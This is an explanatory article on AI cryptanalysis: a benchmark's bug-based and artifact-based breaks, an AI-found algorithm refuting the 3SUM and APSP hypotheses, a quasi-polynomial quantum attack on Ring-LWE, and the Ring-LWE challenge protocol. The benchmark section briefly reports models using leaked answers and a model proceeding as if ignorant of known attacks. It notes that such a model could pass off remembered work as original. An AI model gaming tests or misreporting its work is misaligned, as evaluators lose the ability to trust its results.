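Fluri and colleagues weakened the Tier 2 schemes so that models would have a realistic chance of breaking them and the benchmark could run the attacks. For AES and some other ciphers, they used the reduced versions that cryptographers usually study. For most of the rest, they gave each scheme's specification to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to propose three sets of parameters that should take about 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break, respectively.

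Such targets are hard to hit because security does not fall smoothly as a scheme shrinks. The best attack on AES takes about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. In an unfamiliar scheme, a parameter that is slightly too small can leave no security.

Shrinking can also introduce a new weakness. Suppose a hash function has eight rounds and reads one word of the message in each round. If someone removes three rounds but leaves the message at eight words, the function never reads the last three words. Two messages that differ only in the eighth word then have the same hash. This happened in one reduced version of Twister, so Twister appears in the results as both a code bug and a scaling artifact. In the scheme Mersenne-756839, the reduction shrank one parameter but left a block of memory that depended on it at full size.

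Each model had eight or nine successes of this kind, mostly on the easiest versions. If each success involved a different scheme, they make up about a third of the 24 schemes GLM-5.2 broke and about a seventh of the 61 Mythos 5 broke. Counting them can therefore make a weaker model look closer to a stronger one than it is.

Excluding these artifacts makes the differences between models clearer. On the easiest versions, the models had between 13 and 38 genuine breaks. On the hardest, Mythos 5 had about eight, and each of the other four had roughly one. Most of these attacks adapt textbook methods to the reduced parameters, and the researchers do not expect them to work on the full schemes.

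### Which checks expose which flaws

The transfer test would separate most of these cases, but no single check is enough:

| Flaw | New keys | Full size | Independent, correct implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
| Specification gap | Attack works | Attack works | Depends on how the programmer fills the gap |
| Implementation bug | Attack works | Attack works | Attack fails |
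| Scaling artifact | Attack works | Attack fails | Attack may work, if the new version is shrunk in the same way |

Testing with new keys exposes none of the four flaws. EMBLEM's code, for example, produces a matrix of zeros with every key. Testing at full size doesn't expose EMBLEM's bug either, because the full-size program contains it. The benchmark's automatic grading therefore accepts both attacks on buggy code and attacks on the design, and only testing against a correct program from another source can distinguish them.

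That check is easy for a hash function, because anyone can run the two colliding messages through another program. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find a collision in a version of the hash function Keccak with six of its 22 rounds, solving a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years. They published both messages and a short stand-alone program for verifying them. During the research, separate referee agents tried to refute each claimed attack without relying on the work of the agents that had found it.

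For encryption schemes like EMBLEM, the tester needs a second working version of the whole scheme, which rarely exists for a candidate that dropped out of a competition years ago. Even then, one extra version isn't enough to identify a gap in the specification. If the second programmer rejects oversized numbers in LIMA, the attack fails on that version and the flaw looks like an ordinary bug in the first. The tester has to read the specification to see whether it requires that check.

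The full-size check rejects scaling artifacts, but it also rejects legitimate attacks on reduced versions, such as the attack on seven-round AES. A tester can tell the two apart by repairing the reduction and rerunning the attack. For the hash function with eight message words and five rounds, the repair would be to shorten the message to five words. An attack that relied on the unread words would then fail, while an attack on the mixing within each round would still work.

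### Why the researchers left the bugs in

Fluri and colleagues knew about many of the bugs and chose not to fix them. They argue that correcting and rechecking every scheme would take too much work, and that each correction would create a version different from the one cryptographers had published and reviewed. They prefer to leave the code alone and report which successes depended on a bug.

The CryptanalysisBench paper also lists "All solutions count" among the reasons why cryptanalysis suits a benchmark. In mathematics, people care about the form of a proof, but any working attack on a real scheme has direct consequences. This is right for users of the software, because an attacker who gets in through a bug does as much damage as one with a new theorem, as the weak RSA keys showed.

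The principle works less well for measuring cryptanalysis. Few people use the reference code of an eliminated candidate, so a bug in it has little practical effect. Finding such a bug also takes a different skill from finding a flaw in the mathematics. If breaks that rely on bugs were excluded, the Tier 1 scores would fall from 86 to 67 percent for Mythos 5 and from 65 to 51 percent for GLM-5.2. The share of breaks that rely on bugs also varies with the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model tested for comparison, broke only nine Tier 1 schemes, and just over half of those breaks were genuine.

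The lower scores could understate what the models can do, because a model that has found a bug has no reason to keep looking for another solution. Leaked answers raised the same problem, since models that had used a leak often solved the task when they tried again without it.

MiniMax's November results show that this distinction matters. The company's model broke the underlying problems of two of the ten schemes that had fallen only to bugs, the hash function Blender and the key-agreement scheme LOCKER. In Blender, it found the bugs but also broke the design, producing collisions in at most 2.3 seconds on one processor core. In LOCKER, it patched memory errors in the code and then attacked the mathematical problem. It reduced a matrix in the calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds at all the proposed sizes.

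The earlier classification of Blender and LOCKER was still correct, because it described the attacks that the first five models had used.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A trace is a good source for what an attack does, because it includes the code and the experiments that led to it. It is less reliable on where the idea came from, because every scheme in Tier 1 has a published attack that a model may have read about during training. Fluri and colleagues call any attack on the design "genuine", including one the model remembered.

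The scheme is equally broken whether a model remembered the attack or derived it, but the difference matters for predicting how the model would do on a scheme that nobody has studied. The instructions made the traces harder to interpret, because they told models to work from first principles and not to recall known solutions. Mythos 5 wrote about one scheme that "it was broken, known attacks exist", and then carried on as if it did not know them. A model that follows such an instruction could present a remembered attack as a new derivation.

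CryptanalysisBench tried to separate knowledge from skill by giving three models the published attack along with the source code. With the attack, Opus 4.8 broke 45 Tier 1 schemes instead of 36, Sonnet 5 broke 40 instead of 37, and Mythos 5 broke 44 instead of 42. Opus 4.8 improved mostly by choosing better targets. Without the attack, it had often tried to recover a whole key when a simple forgery would have been enough. In nearly half of the successful cases, the models never opened the document describing the attack. Sonnet 5 once took it for a leaked solution and decided to avoid it.

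Giving a model the paper describing a published attack could even make it do worse. Sonnet 5 had originally forged a signature for the pqsigRM scheme in seconds, using the public verification equation. When given the paper, it attempted the published key recovery, which needs about 4,000 requests, and ran out of time.

An attack published after a model's training ended is a better test of whether the model is relying on memory. In May 2026, cryptographers published a new attack on the core of AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The developers of all the tested models give training cutoffs of January 2026 or earlier. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with several public starting values. Each value gives the attacker more equations, so the attack is harder with fewer values. The published method takes less than a minute with 127 values, about an hour with 15 and about 33 hours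 with 11.

The researchers gave the task to the five models and the older Opus 4.7. Two models succeeded with an unlimited number of values, and two others succeeded with 150 and with 25. None succeeded with 15 or 11. The failures at 11 are not very informative, because the published attack would not have finished within the two-hour limit. No model used the published method at any level, even where it was the fastest option. The successful models had apparently worked out a less powerful attack for themselves. They collected enough simple equations to solve for the secret directly, and two of them combined pairs of equations in a way that the paper does not use.

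### Sixteen hours instead of two

In the main test, all five models failed on three Tier 1 schemes, including SIKE. They identified SIKE and the Castryck and Decru attack that broke it, but could not program the attack within two hours, even with the paper.

Fluri and colleagues then gave sixteen hours per task to Mythos 5. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours with the Castryck–Decru attack, and its Tier 1 total rose from 42 to 47 of 49. In Tier 2, the number of schemes it broke in at least one version rose from 61 to 75.

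When every Tier 2 version is counted separately, 57 tasks changed from failure to success and 12 changed from success to failure. In about 49 of the 57, the model had found the weakness during the two-hour run and only needed more time to build the attack or finish a search. For the signature scheme MQDSS, it first found a method that would take 45 hours of processor time, then found an almost instantaneous one with the longer time limit.

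A laptop can break SIKE in minutes, but under the two-hour limit its result was indistinguishable from that of a scheme nobody knows how to break. An unsolved task is therefore weak evidence about a scheme's security unless one also knows how much effort went into the attempt.

With more time, Mythos 5 broke nine more Tier 2 schemes at full strength, again mostly through errors in the code rather than flaws in the design.

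Even sixteen hours is too short to run an attack that takes 2^100 operations. The benchmark can grade only attacks that finish, so it would have to reject a correct attack on seven-round AES. The researchers suggest adding games written in the language of proof-checking software, where a model would prove that its attack works without running it. Part of the difficulty would then lie in stating the theorem. Matthew Green warned in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that such proofs depend heavily on the phrasing of the theorem, which often takes a human expert to check.

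## Assumptions refuted without breaking any key in use

Some attacks outperform older methods only on inputs far larger than any in use. AI models found two such attacks in late 2026. The first refuted two hypotheses about how much work certain basic computing tasks require. The second showed that a quantum computer's work on some lattice problems grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had believed. Both contradict widely held beliefs about the underlying problems, although on a naive reading of the transfer test they would fail the comparison with the best generic attack.

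### Growth rates and actual costs

The *asymptotic cost* of a method describes how its work grows with input size. Its *concrete cost* is the work it needs at one particular size.

Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to larger tables, it needs about n^2.807. In general, if a new method lowers the exponent by δ, it saves a factor of n^δ, and

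$$n^{\delta} = 2 \quad\text{when}\quad n = 2^{1/\delta}.$$

For Strassen's method, δ is 0.193, so it halves the number of multiplications at about n = 36. It also needs extra additions, so programmers use it only for much larger tables, but computers handle tables of that size every day.

The formula ignores constant factors, which can be decisive. A method that takes 10^50 × n² steps scales better than one that takes n³ steps, but it is slower until n exceeds 10^50.

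A cryptographic assumption is about how fast the work of an attack grows with key size, so it can fail while every key in use stays safe, as in the earlier example of an n^10 factoring method. The reverse happened with HAWK. The Hacker News noted that an attack reduced the estimated work at the proposed sizes but remained exponential.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The *3SUM problem* is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, fixes one number and looks for a pair that cancels it. With −7 fixed, the pair must add up to 7, and the search starts from the two ends of the remaining list:

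- −3 + 8 = 5 is too small, so the left end moves up.
- 1 + 8 = 9 is too large, so the right end moves down.
- 1 + 5 = 6 is too small, so the left end moves up.
- 2 + 5 = 7 is a match.

Each fixed number takes at most n such steps, so the whole search takes about n².

The *all-pairs shortest paths problem* (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of places in a network of n places, given the lengths of the direct connections. A textbook method takes each place in turn and checks whether a detour through it shortens any route. If the road from A to B is 9 kilometers long, but A to C is 3 and C to B is 4, the detour through C reduces the distance to 7. The method checks n² pairs for each of the n places, so it takes about n³ steps.

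Decades of work had produced only small savings, which for 3SUM amounted to powers of log n. Computer scientists therefore hypothesized that no algorithm solves 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and separately that none solves APSP in n^(3−ε) steps.

No encryption standard relies on these hypotheses, because the gap they imply between a user's work and an attacker's is too small. If writing down a 3SUM instance takes 2^30 steps, solving it takes at most about 2^60, far short of the 2^128 that cryptographers want. The hypotheses also concern the hardest inputs, while cryptographic assumptions concern random ones. They were mainly used in *fine-grained complexity*, the study of exactly how fast problems can be solved. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) listed them among the field's three main hypotheses.

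### How one algorithm refuted both

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

The central algorithm multiplies two thin tables, X with N rows and D columns and Y with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Suppose only one in every √D of the product's N² entries is needed. Each entry takes about D multiplications, so computing the needed ones separately takes about N²√D. Fast methods for the whole product take slightly more than N² operations. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, which is less than one operation per entry of the product.

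This helps with 3SUM and APSP because both can be turned into questions about triangles in networks. Suppose each row of X records which of D go-betweens one of N people on the left knows, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each column of Y does the same for one of N people on the right. If Ann's row is 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's column is 0, 1, 1, 1, their entry in the product XY is 2, the number of go-betweens they share. If Ann and Bob also know each other, each shared go-between completes a triangle.

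Researchers had already proved that a fast enough algorithm for finding such triangles would also solve 3SUM and APSP faster than the hypotheses allow. They saw this as good evidence that the triangle problem was hard, because it had to be hard if either hypothesis was true. Claude then found a fast enough algorithm, which refuted both hypotheses.

The algorithm modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which, like Strassen's, breaks a large multiplication into a tree of smaller ones. The new version skips every branch that contributes nothing to the wanted entries. This would save little with most known methods, because their wanted entries depend on too many branches. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried the idea with other multiplication formulas and failed. Coppersmith's method uses a formula by Arnold Schönhage in which enough branches can be skipped.

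### A factor of two at 2^1250

The new algorithm solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. With constant factors ignored, these are the speedups over n² and n³:

| Size n | 3SUM | APSP |
|---|---|---|
| a billion | 1.017 | 1.010 |
| 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 2^1250 | 2 | 1.54 |
| 2^2000 | 3.03 | 2 |

The earlier algorithms for 3SUM save more than the new one at any realistic input size. Even a method that saves just one factor of log n does better until n reaches about 2^17,600. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also call the constants in their algorithms "enormous". They expect that the exponents can be improved, and they left out some slightly better ones because the algorithms were much more complicated.

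The new algorithm refutes the hypotheses because they ruled out any reduction of the exponent, however small. It would still probably be slower than the textbook method on every list that fits in a computer. It works on every input, so the refutation doesn't depend on badly chosen ones.

### Conclusions that relied on the hypotheses

Fine-grained complexity is largely a network of *reductions*, methods for converting one problem into another. For example, Vassilevska Williams and Williams proved in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either APSP and several other problems all have algorithms with an exponent below 3, or none of them do. Those reductions remain valid, so the speedup for APSP now extends to the other problems. One problem that benefits is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

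For other problems, the refutation removes evidence of hardness without providing a faster algorithm. One such problem is deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line. Researchers knew that an algorithm solving it in n^(2−ε) steps would give one for 3SUM, which seemed a good reason not to expect such an algorithm. Now that 3SUM has one, it is an open question whether this problem does too. Someone could propose a weaker hypothesis, such as that 3SUM needs at least n^1.9 steps, and the reductions would give correspondingly weaker limits. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest another option, restricting the hypotheses to algorithms that avoid this kind of algebra. They write that "the hypotheses were made to be tested" and regard the refutation as a success for the field.

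Some *proofs of work* are also affected. A proof of work is a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve but little to check, and Bitcoin uses one based on a hash function. In 2017 Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan designed others based on 3SUM and APSP. They proved that anyone who could solve their 3SUM puzzles with much less than n² work could also solve 3SUM itself that fast. Now that 3SUM has a faster algorithm, their proof no longer rules out a shortcut for the puzzles. Nobody has found one yet, and the new algorithm doesn't provide one, because the reduction turns 3SUM problems into puzzles, not puzzles into 3SUM problems.

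The same researchers had a third version, based on the orthogonal vectors problem. The main reason to believe that problem was hard was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the third of the field's main hypotheses, which concerns the difficulty of satisfying many logical conditions at once. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's technique does not affect that hypothesis. However, according to a footnote in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), OpenAI has since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker statement that follows from the strong version. The strong version must therefore be false too.

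### Structured equations with errors

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers that formed in late November 2026. Its first assessment covered four papers that Anthropic published on November 30, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on lattice problems, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

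The attack concerns versions of *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The correct equations might be

$$2s_1 + 4s_2 = 9, \qquad 7s_1 + s_2 = 9,$$

and anyone can solve them to find s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 5. If the owner publishes 10 and 8 on the right instead, with errors of +1 and −1, the same calculation gives s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 6. The errors are small, but solving the equations multiplies them until they hide the answer. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way around this.

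Plain LWE needs a separate coefficient for every unknown in every equation, which makes 262,144 coefficients for 512 unknowns and 512 equations. *Ring-LWE* saves space by taking the coefficients from polynomials that multiply under the rule xⁿ = −1, the same rule as in HAWK, so one polynomial supplies the coefficients for n equations. *Module-LWE* combines several such polynomials. The number n is the *degree*, and the number of polynomials in the secret is the *rank*, k. The smallest version of the key-agreement standard ML-KEM has n = 256 and k = 2, so 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 coefficients replace the 262,144.

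This structure makes the standards fast, and the signature standard ML-DSA uses it too. The most practical attacks treat the lattice as unstructured, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, but Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits the structure.

### Quasi-polynomial time

A method runs in *quasi-polynomial time* if its work grows no faster than n raised to some power of log n. A simple example is n^(log₂ n), which falls between polynomial and exponential growth:

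| n | n³ | n^(log₂ n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

CIRG gives the running time of the new attack, apart from polynomial factors, as

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. It applies when n is a power of two, as in the standards. If the rank stays fixed and the degree grows, this is quasi-polynomial. It even grows more slowly than the number field sieve's running time for factoring.

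The attack refutes the assumption that the work of solving Ring-LWE grows exponentially with the degree, as it appears to for lattices without the extra structure. Cryptographers cared about this assumption because they want a modest increase in key size to give a large increase in security. The weaker assumption, that no efficient quantum algorithm solves Ring-LWE, still stands because the attack's running time, n^(log n), eventually exceeds every polynomial.

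Before the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard." He learned afterward that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. In an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he notes this and adds that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank.

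The rank matters because ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising it from 2 to 3 or 4 while keeping the degree at 256. With n = 256, the expression above becomes 2^(64·poly(k)). If poly(k) were k², for instance, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would quadruple the exponent. The exponent of an ordinary lattice attack would only double, because it grows roughly in proportion to the total dimension, kn. In that case, the new attack would become even slower relative to ordinary attacks as ML-KEM's keys got longer.

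By contrast, the forthcoming signature standard FN-DSA, which NIST developed from Falcon, comes in two sizes, degree 512 and degree 1,024, and a larger degree favors the new attack. Ryan lists FN-DSA among the standards whose security analysis the result could affect, although he considers both sizes much too small for the attack to help.

### The cost of attacking ML-KEM

CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. It used AI models to optimize the attack and to help make the estimate, and it chose assumptions that favor the attacker. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the number of operations as having at least 302 digits.

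This is much worse than guessing. ML-KEM encrypts a random 256-bit value, so an attacker could find it in about 2^256 attempts by encrypting each possible value and comparing the result with the intercepted message. The best lattice attacks need far fewer steps, but still far too many for anyone to carry out.

The expression n^(log₂ n) gives only 2^64 for n = 256, so the remaining cost comes from the constants and the rank. To reach 2^1000, they must multiply the exponent by more than 15. An invented example shows how far this pushes back the point where the new method wins. Suppose it takes n^(16 log₂ n) steps and the older method takes 2^(n/4):

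| Degree n | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^1,024 | 2^64 |
| 8,192 | 2^2,704 | 2^2,048 |
| 16,384 | 2^3,136 | 2^4,096 |

The new method becomes faster than the older attack only at key sizes where both are infeasible. A real user would never need a key that large, because the older attack is already infeasible at a small fraction of that size.

The transfer test's comparison with the best generic attack therefore gives opposite answers for n = 256 and for very large n. Both answers are correct, because the first is about the security of today's keys and the second is about what happens as the degree grows.

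### NIST's response and the dispute over significance

NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to move to them faster, starting with the most critical systems. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* adds that the agency plans to retire algorithms that quantum computers could break, such as RSA, sooner, but gave no new dates. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies had warned on December 2 of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. NIST's call for speed was therefore not a response to the lattice attack alone.

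CIRG argues for moving quickly to the new standards, even though they have just become a little less trustworthy, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

Opinions on the result's importance varied widely. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its headline from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, called the research very significant but said it did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen and its confidence in unstructured ones had risen.

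Mumtaz was right about the immediate danger. Ryan advised people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because changing keys or algorithms in a hurry carries a greater risk of mistakes. But standards have to last for decades, and until November cryptographers had less reason to think the structure itself was a weakness. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computing resources needed to attack the sizes in use.

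Its recommendations reflect that uncertainty and include choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives even if they are slower. NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

The announcement also produced a small broken challenge. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed on the main paper, posted a hash of its title on November 29 so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson relates that by the next morning, Michael DeBono had recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, notes that the hash was unsalted, meaning Hoskinson had hashed the title without adding random characters. The hash function itself worked as intended, and adding 128 random bits to the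 title would have made the guessing hopeless.

### A lattice algorithm with a mistake in its last step

Nobody can demonstrate the quantum attack by recovering a key, so the evidence has to be a proof. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run the attack, and simulating it on an ordinary computer would become impossible even at small sizes. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites Ryan's remark that this makes such findings hard to verify.

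On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE. It would have been a more far-reaching result than Anthropic's later one. The running time would have grown more slowly, polynomially rather than quasi-polynomially, and the algorithm did not need the structure of Ring-LWE, so it would also have undermined the unstructured lattices that cryptographers regard as safer.

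Chen's algorithm applied only when the errors were very small compared with the modulus. The errors in ML-KEM are larger relative to the modulus, and Chen stated that he had not broken any of NIST's candidates. As with the 2026 result, a check on real keys would have found no flaw, whether or not the theorem was true.

Specialists studied the proof for eight days without knowing whether it was correct. On April 18, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth and last step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim of a polynomial-time algorithm, though he left the paper online because other researchers might find uses for its techniques.

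As with the attack on seven-round AES, nobody could run Chen's algorithm, so readers had to find the error in the argument. The eight correct steps gave no partial break, because the algorithm produces the secret only at the end.

Anthropic's paper has stronger support. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the company also published the main claims in Lean. Lean rejects a proof with a false step, so it should catch an error like Chen's.

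Someone still has to check the wording of the theorem, as Matthew Green warned, and work out what it means for real systems. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond* that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish the security implications people draw from it. For ML-KEM, the theorem gives the growth rate, while the figure 2^1000 comes from CIRG's separate estimate of the computation required.

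### Two ways for an attack to count

The transfer test needs a second way to pass. An attack counts against an assumption if it does at least one of the following:

1. It defeats honest instances at real sizes with less work than the best generic attack.
2. Its work provably grows more slowly than the assumption permits.

A tester can often establish the first by generating fresh keys and running the attack on them. The second requires a proof. Running the attack on small instances is not enough, as the 48-bit factoring experiment showed. The proof also has to cover honestly generated instances, not just special ones such as products of two nearby primes.

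The second route also requires an exact statement of the assumption. This is simple for 3SUM, because the hypothesis specifies an exponent and the new algorithm has a smaller one. For structured lattices, the statement has to specify which quantity grows. The November algorithm refutes the claim that quantum attacks on Ring-LWE take exponential time as the degree increases, but not the corresponding claim about ML-KEM's sequence of sizes, in which the degree stays at 256 and only the rank increases.

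An improved attack could change either verdict. If its exponent did not depend on the rank, its running time would also grow more slowly along ML-KEM's sequence. A version with much smaller constants might beat the older attacks at degree 256, and cryptographers would then have to recalculate the security of keys in use.

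## The Ring-LWE challenges, built to prove that they were made honestly

Anyone can try ordinary attacks on public Ring-LWE puzzles, though nobody can run the November 2026 quantum attack. In *Challenges for Ring-LWE*, Crockett and Peikert (2016) published 516 of these puzzles, ranging from toy examples to ones they thought no government could solve. They also gave evidence that they had generated the puzzles correctly, which is harder to do for Ring-LWE than for factoring because a badly made Ring-LWE puzzle may have no solution.

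### Puzzles with no solution

In a tiny learning-with-errors puzzle, the secret is a single number s, all arithmetic is modulo 17, and the right-hand side of each equation is off by at most 1. The publisher picks s = 3 and multiplies it by the public coefficients 2, 7 and 11, which gives 6, 4 and 16. After adding errors of +1, −1 and +1, the publisher announces 7, 3 and 0. Only s = 3 fits all three numbers to within 1.

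If the publisher announces 7, 12 and 3 instead, no value of s fits. Anyone can discover this by trying all 17 possible secrets. But when there are hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to tell a proper list from a random one, and encryption based on Ring-LWE depends on that difficulty.

A dishonest publisher could therefore set an impossible puzzle and cite the lack of solutions as evidence that Ring-LWE is hard. Factoring challenges don't have this problem. Crockett and Peikert point out that breaking the rules for choosing primes seems only to make the number easier to factor, or at least no harder.

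Challenges can also be impossible by accident. Another team published challenges for plain LWE at about the same time, and a bug left its first set without solutions.

The opposite risk is that a publisher plants a weakness, as in the trapdoored primes described earlier. If a publisher secretly set all the errors to zero, anyone could solve the equations with ordinary algebra, but solving them would not be evidence about how hard properly made instances are.

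### Cut and choose

Crockett and Peikert addressed this with a *cut-and-choose* protocol, named after the fair way to divide a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. It has four steps:

1. For each of the 516 sets of parameters, they generated 32 independent instances and published them all without the secrets. They timestamped the whole collection using the Bitcoin blockchain and named a future moment for each set.
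2. At that moment they took a random number from 0 to 31 from NIST's randomness beacon, a public service that issued 512 new random bits every minute.
3. They revealed the secrets of the other 31 instances. The one that the beacon had picked stayed closed and became the official challenge.
4. Anyone can now check the 31 opened instances by subtracting the exact products from the published numbers and measuring the errors that remain.

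In the toy example, the publisher would open the first list by revealing s = 3, and anyone could then check that the errors were 1, −1 and 1. The publisher could not open the second list, because no secret fits it.

A single bad instance among the 32 escapes only if the beacon happens to pick it, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3 percent. If two or more are bad, at least one of them has to be opened, so the publisher always gets caught. To put an impossible puzzle into k different sets, the publisher has to be lucky k times, with probability

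$$\left(\frac{1}{32}\right)^{k} = 2^{-5k}.$$

For ten sets, the probability is about 10^−15. The protocol is therefore much stronger evidence about the collection than about any one challenge in it. Using 1,000 instances per set would reduce the risk for a single challenge to 0.1 percent, but the publisher would have to generate and distribute about 30 times as much data.

A cheat could try to beat these odds by preparing many collections in advance, waiting for the beacon, and then publishing only a collection in which it left the bad instances hidden. Hiding two bad instances this way would take about 1,024 collections, and hiding five would take about 34 million. Crockett and Peikert ruled this out by announcing a hash of their single collection before the beacon's values appeared, including at a live-streamed conference session.

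### What the protocol does not prove

The check in step 4 only sets an upper limit on the errors. This limit was typically 10 to 15 percent above the largest error in an instance, so a cheat had little room to make the instance harder. (Crockett and Peikert also considered *zero-knowledge proofs*, which would have shown that a solution existed without revealing it, but the known methods could not exclude errors twice as large as claimed.) Errors that are too small still pass the check and make an instance easier. This would help someone who wants to stage a break, though not someone who wants Ring-LWE to look hard.

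A second check closes most of that gap. Crockett and Peikert generated each instance from a short random seed and published the seeds of the opened ones, so anyone can run the generator again and compare the results. An instance with unusually small errors would not match the generator's output, so it too would have only a 1/32 chance of escaping detection. But the person checking has to understand and trust the publishers' code, and a publisher could still have tried many seeds and kept the ones they liked.

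The protocol also relies on trust in NIST, because a publisher who could predict or influence the beacon would know which instance would stay closed. Crockett and Peikert called this "not entirely ideal" but found no practical alternative. Bitcoin's blockchain, for example, produces unpredictable numbers, but others had shown that biasing them was fairly cheap.

The protocol also doesn't show that nobody knows the answers to the official challenges. Crockett and Peikert generated them on a laptop never connected to a network. They kept the passwords on paper, then burned the paper and wiped the disk. Outsiders have to take their word for this. The plain LWE challenges avoided the problem by having three parties generate each puzzle jointly, so that no single party ever had the solution. But two of the three could have secretly produced an unsolvable puzzle, and the process could have been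 audited only after someone had solved the puzzle.

### Sizes, and what has been solved

The Ring-LWE challenges have degrees from 128 to 4,096. Another 60 puzzles, with degrees from 16 to 162, use a variant called Ring-LWR, which rounds the products instead of adding random errors. Crockett and Peikert declined to state bits of security, which they thought would be too imprecise. They instead estimated the *block size*, the dimension of the searches that a standard lattice attack has to perform. The work grows at least exponentially with it. These are their estimates for one series, in which the errors have the same width throughout:

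| Degree | Block size | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 52 | toy |
| 256 | 162 | hard |
| 512 | 382 | very hard |
| 1,024 | 838 | very hard |
| 2,048 | 1,795 | very hard |
| 4,096 | 3,799 | very hard |

The collection also varies the width of the errors, the modulus, the number of equations and the rule for multiplying polynomials, which makes a solution easier to interpret. For example, two of the challenges have degree 256, nearly equal error widths and similar estimated block sizes (162 and 165), but only one uses the rule xⁿ = −1. If an attack solved one easily and failed on the other, the multiplication rule would probably be the reason. An attack that worked only on the narrowest errors would not threaten schemes with wider ones.

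There seems to be no public record of which of these challenges people have solved. More activity has been reported on related collections. In March 2026, XJTLU, a university in Suzhou, announced that a team led by Jintai Ding had solved Kyber-256-k1, the largest of the Bochum Challenges solved so far (XJTLU, 2026). The team had earlier solved Kyber-208.

Judging by its name, Kyber-256-k1 has degree 256 and rank 1, half the dimension of the smallest version of ML-KEM. Knospe notes in an article on ideal lattices that Ring-LWE is the rank-1 case of Module-LWE, so Kyber-256-k1 would be a Ring-LWE puzzle. Crockett and Peikert had rated most of their degree-256 challenges moderate or hard, but the parameters differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

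XJTLU presented the solution as proof that the full standard is "exceptionally robust", but one solved puzzle at a reduced size cannot prove that. Knowing how much computation the solution took could help calibrate estimates for larger sizes, but the announcement describes the computing power only as "far from large-scale".

### Which assumptions a challenge can refute

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) classifies assumptions by how easily a public challenge could show that they are false. Its definitions use a number ε, the highest success rate an attacker can have if the assumption is true. If ε is one in a million, an attack that works on two keys in a million refutes the assumption, but it would almost certainly fail on a single published key.

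| Class | What it takes to expose a false assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
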